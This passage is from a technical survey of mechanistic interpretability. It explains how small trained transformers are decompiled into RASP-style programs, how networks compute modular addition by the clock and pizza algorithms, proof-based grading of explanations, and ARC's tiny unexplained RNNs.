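The new version is linear apart from the constant β, so we can absorb it into the neighbouring weight matrices. If the replacement barely changes the network's outputs, the rest of the translation is exact.

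Take a network with one layer and one attention head. Before the layer, the vector at position i is

```
x_i = E t_i + P p_i
```

where t_i and p_i are the values of `token` and `pos`, and the matrices E and P hold the network's codes for symbols and positions. The head's score for positions i and j is the product of a query Q x_i and a key K x_j. Multiplying it out gives four terms:

```
score(i, j) = t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK E) t_j
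            + t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK P) p_j
            + p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK E) t_j
            + p_iᵀ (PᵀQᵀK P) p_j
```

Each term becomes one selector. Since t and p each contain a single 1, a term looks up one entry of the matrix in brackets. In EᵀQᵀKE, the entry in row "a" and column "b" is the amount the head adds to the score when the query symbol is "a" and the key symbol is "b". The rows and columns of this matrix correspond to symbols, so a reader can interpret its entries, unlike those of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing on their own. The matrix's size depends only on the alphabet, not on the width of the residual stream.

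After softmax turns the scores into weights w_ij, the head outputs

```
Σ_j w_ij V x_j = V E (Σ_j w_ij t_j) + V P (Σ_j w_ij p_j)
```

where V combines the head's value and output matrices. The two sums in brackets are new variables, a weighted histogram of the symbols so far and a weighted histogram of their positions. The whole network becomes a program of 13 lines, shown here without the matrices:

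```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)
logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2 + logits3 + logits4 + logits5)
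```

The same construction works layer by layer, because the residual stream is always a sum of matrices times variables. So any GPT-2-style transformer that satisfies the assumption about layer normalisation has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, and we can compute that program from the weights (the translation theorem).

The program's length is a problem. If a layer receives v variables, each head needs v² selectors, one for every pair of variables, and v aggregates. With four heads, attention increases the number of variables from v to 5v, because each head makes its own version of all v. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate MLPs that read one variable each, which doubles the number to 10v. A network that starts with `token` and `pos` therefore has 2 × 10^L variables after L layers.

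For one layer, v is 2. The four heads take 4 × (4 + 2) = 24 lines, the split MLP takes 10, and the 20 resulting variables need a `project` line each. A constant term and the prediction bring the total to 56. The same count for deeper networks gives:

| Layers | Variables | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

Sixteen million of the lines in the last row are selectors in the fourth layer. The table gives the lengths of the programs that the simplification starts from, and these programs only approximate the networks because they split the MLPs. The exact translation leaves the MLPs whole. For the four-layer network, it has 331,700 lines by the same method of counting, which is still far too many to read.

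Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP and C-RASP define the same functions if D-RASP programs don't use `pos`, round their results to a fixed precision, and use only −∞ and logarithms of positive rational numbers in their matrices. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a score of log q gives a weight proportional to q, and −∞ gives a weight of zero. A C-RASP program can then compute the rounded averages by comparing weighted counts.

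### Cutting the program down

Writing out all the lines of a deep network before testing them would take far too much memory. The pruning therefore starts with connections between whole components, as circuit discovery does. Cutting the connection from one head to the value of a later head removes every path that runs through both, and so many lines at once. The method then writes out the surviving paths as separate variables and prunes those. Finally, it expands the surviving attention scores into selectors and prunes them too.

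To cut a connection, the method replaces what flows through it with a learned constant, the same at every position, so that it no longer carries information about the input. Each connection has a trainable probability of being kept. Training minimises

```
KL(original network, pruned network) + λ · (expected number of connections)
```

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It also learns the constants that simplify layer normalisation. A larger λ gives a shorter program that usually matches the network less well. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with many values of λ and chose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Match accuracy is strict, because a program gets credit for an input only if its prediction agrees with the network's at every scored position.

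The remaining matrices and MLPs may still be hard to read, so the method tries to replace them with named primitives from a library. For matrices, the library includes `k==q`, which selects positions where key and query are equal, and `k==q-1`, which selects the previous position. For MLPs, one primitive leaves the input unchanged, and another "hardens" it by putting a 1 at the largest entry and 0 everywhere else. The method accepts a primitive only if the program still matches the network well enough.

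When no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. When none fits an MLP, the method lists sample inputs, along with the symbols that the MLP makes more or less likely, for a person to interpret.

### Three extracted programs

For the most frequent character in a string, Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer network and a four-layer network, each with four heads. The 56 lines of one and the 16,201,616 lines of the other both shrank to the same three:

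```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(q==k), special_op=(uniform selection))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Attention is uniform because the list of selectors is empty. Given "o b r o" between the markers BOS (beginning of sequence) and SEP (separator), the program averages six tokens at SEP, so `a1` is 2/6 for "o" and 1/6 for each of the others. The `project` line multiplies the entries for ordinary characters by 10,000 and leaves out the two markers. The score is therefore about 3,333 for "o" and 1,667 for "b" and "r".

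After softmax, the program assigns nearly all the probability to "o". The network may assign it less, but match accuracy depends only on which symbol has the highest probability. By that measure, the final programs agree with the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and with the four-layer network on 100%, with both figures rounded.

The copying task gives the network a string without repeated symbols, followed by SEP, and the network has to write the string out again. Leaving out the special treatment of markers, the extracted program is

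```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + bias)
```

Suppose the string is 14 23 6 9, and the network has already written 14 and 23:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
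| `a1` | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |

At each position, `a1` holds the previous symbol. At position 7 the current symbol is 23, and the only position where `a1` is 23 is position 3. The program copies the symbol at position 3, 6, which is the correct continuation. The special treatment of markers starts the copy after SEP, and the bias makes the program output an end marker (EOS) when there is nothing left to copy.

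Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, and Friedman and colleagues' letter-and-digit network also learned a version of it. Their code needed a separate rule for each position, while here `k==q-1` covers all positions.

The sorting network has one layer and one head, and its program has five lines:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
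new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The matrix `a` gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. If the input is 10 15 4 9 and the network has just written 9, most of the attention goes to 10 and less to 15. The MLP hardens this attention histogram, so only 10 is left. At SEP, the head attends to the smallest number, which starts the output. After 15 there is no larger number, so attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to make EOS likely.

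The algorithm differs from the sorting algorithms Weiss and colleagues described, which compute the whole output at once. This network writes one number at a time, so at each step it only has to find the next larger one. The algorithm is also much easier to follow than the 300 lines of heuristics Friedman and colleagues extracted.

However, the line count makes the sorting program look simpler than it is. No primitive fitted the MLP or the matrix `a`, which has 22,500 entries for the 150 ordinary numbers alone. Huang and colleagues worked out what both do by looking at heatmaps. Across all the extracted programs, primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs.

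One program, for strings with an even number of a's, leaves the only hard step of the task unexplained. It finds the position of BOS, then passes that position and the current one to an MLP, whose output determines whether the string may end. The hard step is telling whether the distance between the two positions is even or odd, and the program leaves this to an `element_wise_op` with no further description. Sample outputs alternate as they should, which is evidence of what the MLP computes, but they don't show how it does so.

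### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. Training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and test inputs had up to 150. They shifted the positions by random offsets so that training covered every position code. For the formal languages, the inputs were all valid strings, and the task was to predict after each symbol which symbols could come next.

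For each task, they tried all 108 combinations of several depths, widths, numbers of heads, learning rates and dropout rates, and kept the network that generalized best to longer inputs. For some tasks, they also kept other networks for comparison.

| | Generalized, decompiled | Generalized, not decompiled | Did not generalize, not decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

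The networks did not generalize to longer inputs on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. Addition is not a good test of the conjecture, because its network got only 50% of the answers right even at the training lengths. The parity network got 93.9% right at those lengths and 63.2% on the longest inputs.

Among the algorithmic tasks, the pattern also holds for different networks trained on the same task. The method decompiled a string-reversal network with two layers and one head, which was 99% accurate on the longest inputs. It failed on a larger one with two layers and four heads, which was perfect at the training lengths but got all the longest inputs wrong. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the method also worked on a network with four layers.

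Three of the successes on formal languages are less impressive because their programs don't use attention. For strings of 1s, the program is a single constant, because the allowed next symbols never change. The programs for "10" repeated and for blocks of a's, b's, c's, d's and e's in that order only look up the current symbol in a table. Brackets nested up to four deep are a better test, because the program has to compare counts.

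For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained one architecture ten times, from different random starting weights, to see how much depends on chance. They then compared the pruned computation graphs, which record the components a network uses, with the final programs.

| Task | Generalized (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) | Different graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
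| Most frequent character | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved bit strings | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting up from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversing, no repeated symbols | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The top row is the best evidence that programs are a useful level of description. Its ten networks produced seven different graphs but only one program. A program, unlike a graph, doesn't specify which head in which layer performs the computation, so networks that implement the same mechanism in different places can share a program. Four of the eight tasks had fewer programs than graphs.

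The table also shows that length generalization and decompilation are only loosely related in individual networks. Two networks for the interleaved strings yielded programs but did not length-generalize, while at least three that copied strings without repeated pairs length-generalized but did not yield programs. Only one of the ten counting networks length-generalized, although a short program for the task exists. This fits the doubts in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* about how easily training finds short programs. The finding that all eight tasks had decompilable networks therefore applies to the best networks, and for some tasks a typical network would have failed.

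The program can also change during training while the outputs hardly change. Huang and colleagues decompiled two stages of one network that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats. Both stages had nearly perfect accuracy. The earlier program uses two selectors, one for each of the last two symbols, and adds their scores. Only a position that matches both gets the full score, so softmax picks it out. (The same effect stopped Tracr from combining two conditions with "or", but it is useful here because the conditions are combined with "and".) By the end of training, an MLP instead combines three neighbouring symbols into one code, which has 4,096 possible values for the 16 ordinary symbols. This makes the later program more complicated.

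Repeating the pruning on the same network gave more stable results. For 17 of 21 networks, every run with at least 90% match accuracy produced a graph that contained the published graph or was contained in it. For ten of them, every run produced the same program.

### Does the failure lie in the network or the method?

Huang and colleagues attribute the method's failures on networks that don't length-generalize to the networks themselves, which may rely on heuristics instead of a short program. But the method only works if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear operation, so it could also fail on a network that does implement a short program.

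They reply that the assumption cannot make a bad program look good, because they always compare the program with the original network, including its original layer normalisation. This is right, and it means that the assumption can only cause the method to miss programs. They also say that it tends to hold for networks that length-generalize, which are the ones expected to contain short programs. (Other researchers have fine-tuned language models to satisfy it at little cost in performance.)

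The five formal languages that the method missed are a problem for the second part of the reply. All five networks were perfect on inputs of up to 150 symbols, but the linear replacement failed in each case. Since only 14 networks length-generalized, such failures do not seem uncommon.

In one of the five cases, the theory predicts the failure because no C-RASP program can represent the language, which consists of strings over 0, 1 and 2 in which only 2s follow the last 0. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network may have done so well only because they did not design a harder test.

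For the bracket languages, however, the method decompiled networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but failed on the network with a limit of three. A limit of three doesn't require a different kind of algorithm, so this failure probably comes from how that particular network used layer normalisation.

Huang and colleagues also pruned the failed networks with layer normalisation left intact. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90% match accuracy, which suggests that layer normalisation was not the only thing making them hard to simplify.

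Another possible explanation is that the matching requirement was too strict. Programs had to match the networks on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including long inputs on which a network's errors might follow no pattern. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs, and repeated the extraction using only inputs of up to 50 symbols.

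Three of the six could then be simplified, but the resulting programs no longer match the networks' predictions on longer inputs, so they can't explain why the networks fail there. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero once layer normalisation was linear. Unpredictable errors can't explain this, because these networks gave almost perfect answers on short inputs. The failed search for a short program doesn't show whether their computation is complicated or is simple in a way that D-RASP cannot express with linear layer normalisation.

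### What 90% agreement leaves out

Huang and colleagues justify their choice of a 90% threshold by common sense. The threshold is stricter than it sounds for tasks with long outputs, because a single wrong symbol makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If errors at 50 scored positions were independent, agreement on 90% of inputs would require agreement at about 99.8% of positions. For tasks with one output symbol, such as finding the most frequent character, the two rates are the same.

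They applied the threshold after pruning, and replacing matrices and MLPs later sometimes lowered the score. Of the 22 final programs, eight match their networks on 100% of sampled inputs after rounding, 12 on between 90% and 99%, and two on less than 90%. One of these two, a program of about 20 lines for the interleaved bit strings, matches on 80%, while a deeper network for the same task gave a seven-line program that matches on 97%. The other, a counting program, matches on 86%, and a second network for that task also gave a better match.

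Higher accuracy on the task doesn't always mean a better description of the network. Replacing the learned matrices in the copying program with primitives raised its accuracy on the task from 93% to 100%, but its match accuracy only from 92% to 94%. These figures are hard to reconcile because the network is at least 99% accurate at every length tested, so a program with 100% accuracy should almost always agree with it. Perhaps the two rates come from different inputs.

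Pruning also gives the program some freedom to fit the network's outputs, because it learns the constants that replace cut connections and the smaller MLPs that replace a split one. A line with a split MLP therefore describes a substitute trained to have the same effect as the original, rather than the network's own weights. The attention lines represent those weights more directly, at least until a primitive replaces their matrices.

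The sorting program matches its network's output on 90% of inputs. It explains how the network usually sorts, but finding out when the network makes mistakes would require the part of the computation that pruning removed.

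## Small trained networks described by hand and checked by proof

Huang and colleagues' automatic method left several MLPs without a readable description. For a few small networks, researchers have instead worked out the algorithm by hand. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, meaning that it subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claimed to have fully reverse-engineered it.

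### Addition as rotation

The network takes the input "a b =" and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. It has four attention heads, an MLP with 512 neurons, and no layer normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first and answered nearly all the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

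The algorithm treats numbers as angles, as a clock does when four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

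A third identity gives the score for each possible answer c:

```
cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
```

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The subtraction of 113 happens automatically because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles.

An example is 50 + 80 with k = 14. Each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6°, so after we remove full circles, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. Their cosines are 0.34 and 0.85, and their sines are 0.94 and −0.53. The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum, which is the point at 38.2°. That is also the angle of 17, the correct answer.

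One frequency isn't enough in practice, because 25 is only 3.2° away from 17 on this circle and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. With equal weights, three of the candidates compare as follows:

| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
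| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

### What the ablations showed

Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies by using a Fourier transform to split the patterns in the network's weights into waves. The matrix that turns MLP activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

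They then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network assigns a high probability to the right answer.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
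| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random gives a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than chance. The third row is the strongest result for the description, and few descriptions of a trained transformer predict its answers this well. A single wrong answer among the roughly 8,900 test pairs would raise the average loss above 7 × 10⁻⁵, so both the network and the formula must be right on all of them.

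The same row also shows that the description is incomplete. The formula has a lower loss than the network, so the network must be doing something else that makes its answers slightly less certain. The five cosines leave 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained. Nanda and colleagues also left 79 of the 512 neurons out of the replacement because a single-frequency formula did not fit them well enough.

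A larger gap is in the middle of the network. The identities require multiplication, but an MLP neuron only takes a weighted sum and sets negative results to zero. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs look like products of sines and cosines, and that two of the attention heads produce similar products. But they only fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs and did not explain how the MLP's weights produce those outputs.

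### A second algorithm for the same task

Attention can multiply, because it scales the vector from one position by a weight that may depend on another position. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this multiplication by training one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention weights. The networks with ordinary attention learned the algorithm just described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while those with constant attention learned a different one, called the pizza.

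In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the points for a and b, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10, whose sum is also 6 on the clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. The score for an answer c is

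```
|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))
```

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and it makes the algorithm fail when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting a constant-attention network to one of its circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as predicted. The pizza formula then explained 99.2% of the variation in the logits, against 75.4% for the clock formula. With three circles, accuracy was higher, at 91.4%, because different pairs are opposite each other on each circle.

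Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention. As attention increased, the algorithm that networks usually learned changed quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention for this change to occur. But many networks learned neither algorithm. By a fairly strict criterion, the number codes formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these to future work. So even a good description of the original network may not apply to another network trained on the same task.

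*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the rotation idea to other mathematical groups, such as groups of permutations, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different solutions to modular addition share a single abstract algorithm.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that earlier analyses of multiplication modulo a prime found networks using every frequency because they ordered the numbers by size. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. If we order the numbers by these exponents instead, the network again uses only a few frequencies, and its algorithm is addition on a circle.

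### How the MLP doubles an angle

In the pizza algorithm, the midpoint lies at the angle s = w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite it, but the final score depends on the full angle w(a+b), so the MLP has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every input and showed that it does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP does this.

They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has its own offset angle φ. It responds to the input in proportion to max(0, cos(s + φ)), and it adds to the score for c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output offset is almost exactly twice the input offset, and the offsets of different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding up the areas of narrow rectangles under a curve, which approximates an integral:

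```
∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3) · cos(2s − wc)
```

with φ running over the full circle. Since 2s is w(a+b), the result is the required score. No single neuron doubles the angle, but the sum over all of them does.

This account also explained why the clock formula fitted the network's logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, even though the network has constant attention. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency. That signal adds a multiple of −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which supports the right answer most strongly when a and b are opposite each other, where the pizza algorithm fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. The extra circles may have little effect on which answer gets the highest logit, since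 the main circles alone get 99.7% right, yet still change the logits noticeably.

Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention, so their integral doesn't explain the MLP of the original mod-113 network. They trained 150 more networks from different starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights.

### Grading a description by what it proves

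One way to test an explanation of an MLP is to check whether it saves any work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this test precise in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then judge the explanation by how high the bound is and how short the proof is. Both measures are necessary, because running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding, and proving that accuracy is at least zero takes no work.

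Their test case was a transformer with one attention head and no MLP, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 such networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The mechanism is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so for the input 40, 39, 39, 39 the 40 gets about 53% of the attention and narrowly wins. (Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 contains nothing larger.)

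The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To cover the input 5, 12, 40, 38, it checks simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as 5, 5, 40, 38 and 12, 12, 40, 38. These keep the largest number and the last number, and contain at most one other value. If the network is right on all of them, it must be right on the original. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

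The shortest proofs rely on the description of the mechanism and use the worst case for everything it leaves out. They never go through combinations of three numbers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

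The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times less computation than the cubic one but leaves 30% of the answers without a guarantee, although the network gets nearly all of them right.

The bound drops because the proof takes the worst case of each part of a score separately, even when the parts depend on the same number. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 for one value of y, and 0 and 10 for the other. The score is always 10, but adding the separate worst cases guarantees only 0, because they occur at different values of y. The averaging trick in the table reduces this loss by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

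Small errors with no known pattern cause the same problem. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 100. In a network, the errors also pass through several matrices. Attention scores in the max-of-four networks depend almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, a component about 620 times as strong as the next one. Yet when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the scores separately and assumed that the resulting errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

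Yip and colleagues had the same problem when they applied this standard to their integral. The network's sum differs from the integral by only 3% to 5%, but without running every input they could only prove that the difference is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Rectangles that are too tall often offset nearby ones that are too short, and Yip and colleagues had no way to account for this in the proof without heavy computation.

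The standard has a clear advantage over match accuracy because a proved bound covers the whole domain, not just a sample of inputs. But a low bound may mean either that the description is wrong or only that nobody can prove the remaining errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, networks closer to the idealised mechanism tended to get better bounds, so the bounds do reflect how faithful a description is. They also concede that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

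### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

Gross and colleagues suggest avoiding the worst-case problem by estimating typical behaviour instead of guaranteeing it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, takes this approach. In 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding a network completely. The collection has four families, each trained on one algorithmic task. The transformers contain attention but no MLPs, according to *candle-mi 0.1.8*, a software library that supports the collection.

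ARC has spent most of its time on RNNs that read a list of real numbers and report the position of the second largest. It counts an explanation as successful if it lets one calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples, at least as efficiently as random sampling could estimate it. A stricter test, called surprise accounting, adds up, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. For a full understanding, this total should be no more than the number of bits training used to select the network.

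| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not understood |

The smallest network has two neurons, and ARC's analysis suggested a version that one can build by hand and that never makes a mistake. Its state (u, v) starts at (0, 0) and changes with each input x by

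```
new u = max(0, −u + v + x)
new v = max(0,  u − v − x)
```

The first position's score is u − v, and the second's is v − u. For the list 0.7, 0.3, the state goes from (0.7, 0) to (0, 0.4). The second position has the higher score, which is correct because 0.3 is the second largest number.

The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the coefficients depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, it is enough for the right coefficient to be larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal, and ARC found that they agree to within one part in 2¹¹. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation involves about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of selection in training.

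Even this network has no equivalent finite automaton. After the first input, the hand-built state stores that number exactly. If the first input is 0.7 in one list and 0.6 in another, a second input of 0.65 leads to different answers, so the two states have to remain separate. The same is true of any two different first inputs, however close, since there is always a number between them. By the test that L\* uses to separate states, an automaton for this network would need infinitely many. Extracting automata from other RNNs worked because their inputs came from a small alphabet and the languages needed few distinctions, not just because the networks were recurrent.

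Of course, two numbers and a subtraction are easy to describe without an automaton. The 432-parameter network, with 16 neurons, is much harder. ARC could explain a few of them. Neurons 2 and 4, for example, keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number so far is negative):

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
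| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. Neuron 7 computes the largest number so far minus the latest input, and neurons 1 and 6 do the same but each leave out one earlier position. ARC used the idea of leaving out one position to build a network by hand that gets 99% right. That network needs 22 neurons, though, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in it. The other eleven neurons in the trained network remain unexplained, and most have dense connections that don't separate into parts. The approximations in the explained neurons also introduce errors that grow as the analysis continues, much as they do in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

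Checking every region worked on the smallest network but would fail here because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC could still reduce the work by using approximate symmetries. It would regard a method that matches random sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough. The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to describe. The mod-113 transformer has more than 200,000 weights, but a few formulas cover most of its neurons because they fall into a few large groups that do similar work.

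Martin Keane has since taken up ARC's challenge and sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons". One neuron compares each input with the largest number so far. Keane also built a simplified calculation of the network's final state, which takes as given which neurons are active at each step. This goes well beyond the five neurons ARC explained, but Keane wrote that there was "definitely more to the picture". Keane also wasn't sure that the later analysis had followed ARC's brief, which asks for an estimate of the network's accuracy.

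## Why an automaton fits a recurrent network and a program fits a transformer

ARC's RNNs that compare real numbers have no equivalent finite automaton, but an automaton still has the right form for describing an RNN. Each updates its state by a fixed rule after every symbol. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) treats an RNN as a semiautomaton (an automaton without accepting states) with infinitely many states. A transformer has no update rule of this kind, so a description of how it works needs another form, even when an automaton predicts all its answers.

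### Merging states and finding operations

On a real computer, an RNN has finitely many states. If it has D state units and stores each with k bits, it can be in at most 2^(kD) states, as Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*. A network with 100 units of 16 bits each is therefore already a DFA with up to 2^1600 states, a number with 482 digits. Extraction has to merge these states until a person can read the result.

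A group of an RNN's state vectors can safely be merged into one automaton state if they all give the same output and each input symbol takes them all to the same next group. The automaton's transitions are then the network's own updates with some detail removed, so a correctly extracted automaton can be mechanistically faithful to the RNN. Replacing the network's state with another vector from the same group doesn't change its later outputs, and the automaton predicts how they change if the new vector comes from a different group.

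A transformer keeps a vector for every position instead of overwriting a single one. In a GPT-2-style model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a symbol doesn't change the earlier vectors. If we treat all these vectors as the network's state, the state grows with every symbol. To decide which states are equivalent, we would have to work out which positions matter and how the network combines them. A RASP program expresses this with `select`, which chooses positions, and `aggregate`, which combines their values.

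A unique hard attention transformer is an idealised transformer in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. These transformers recognise exactly the same languages as programs in B-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose variables are all true or false. RNNs with fixed precision recognise the regular languages, as finite automata do.

An automaton can still describe a transformer's behaviour. L\* treats two prefixes as equivalent if, for every continuation, the classifier accepts both resulting strings or rejects both. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language has a DFA exactly when this relation divides all strings into finitely many classes, and the smallest DFA has one state per class. The relation depends only on which strings the classifier accepts, so it applies to any classifier, including a transformer, whether or not the classifier stores a prefix's class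 anywhere.

### One bracket language, two descriptions

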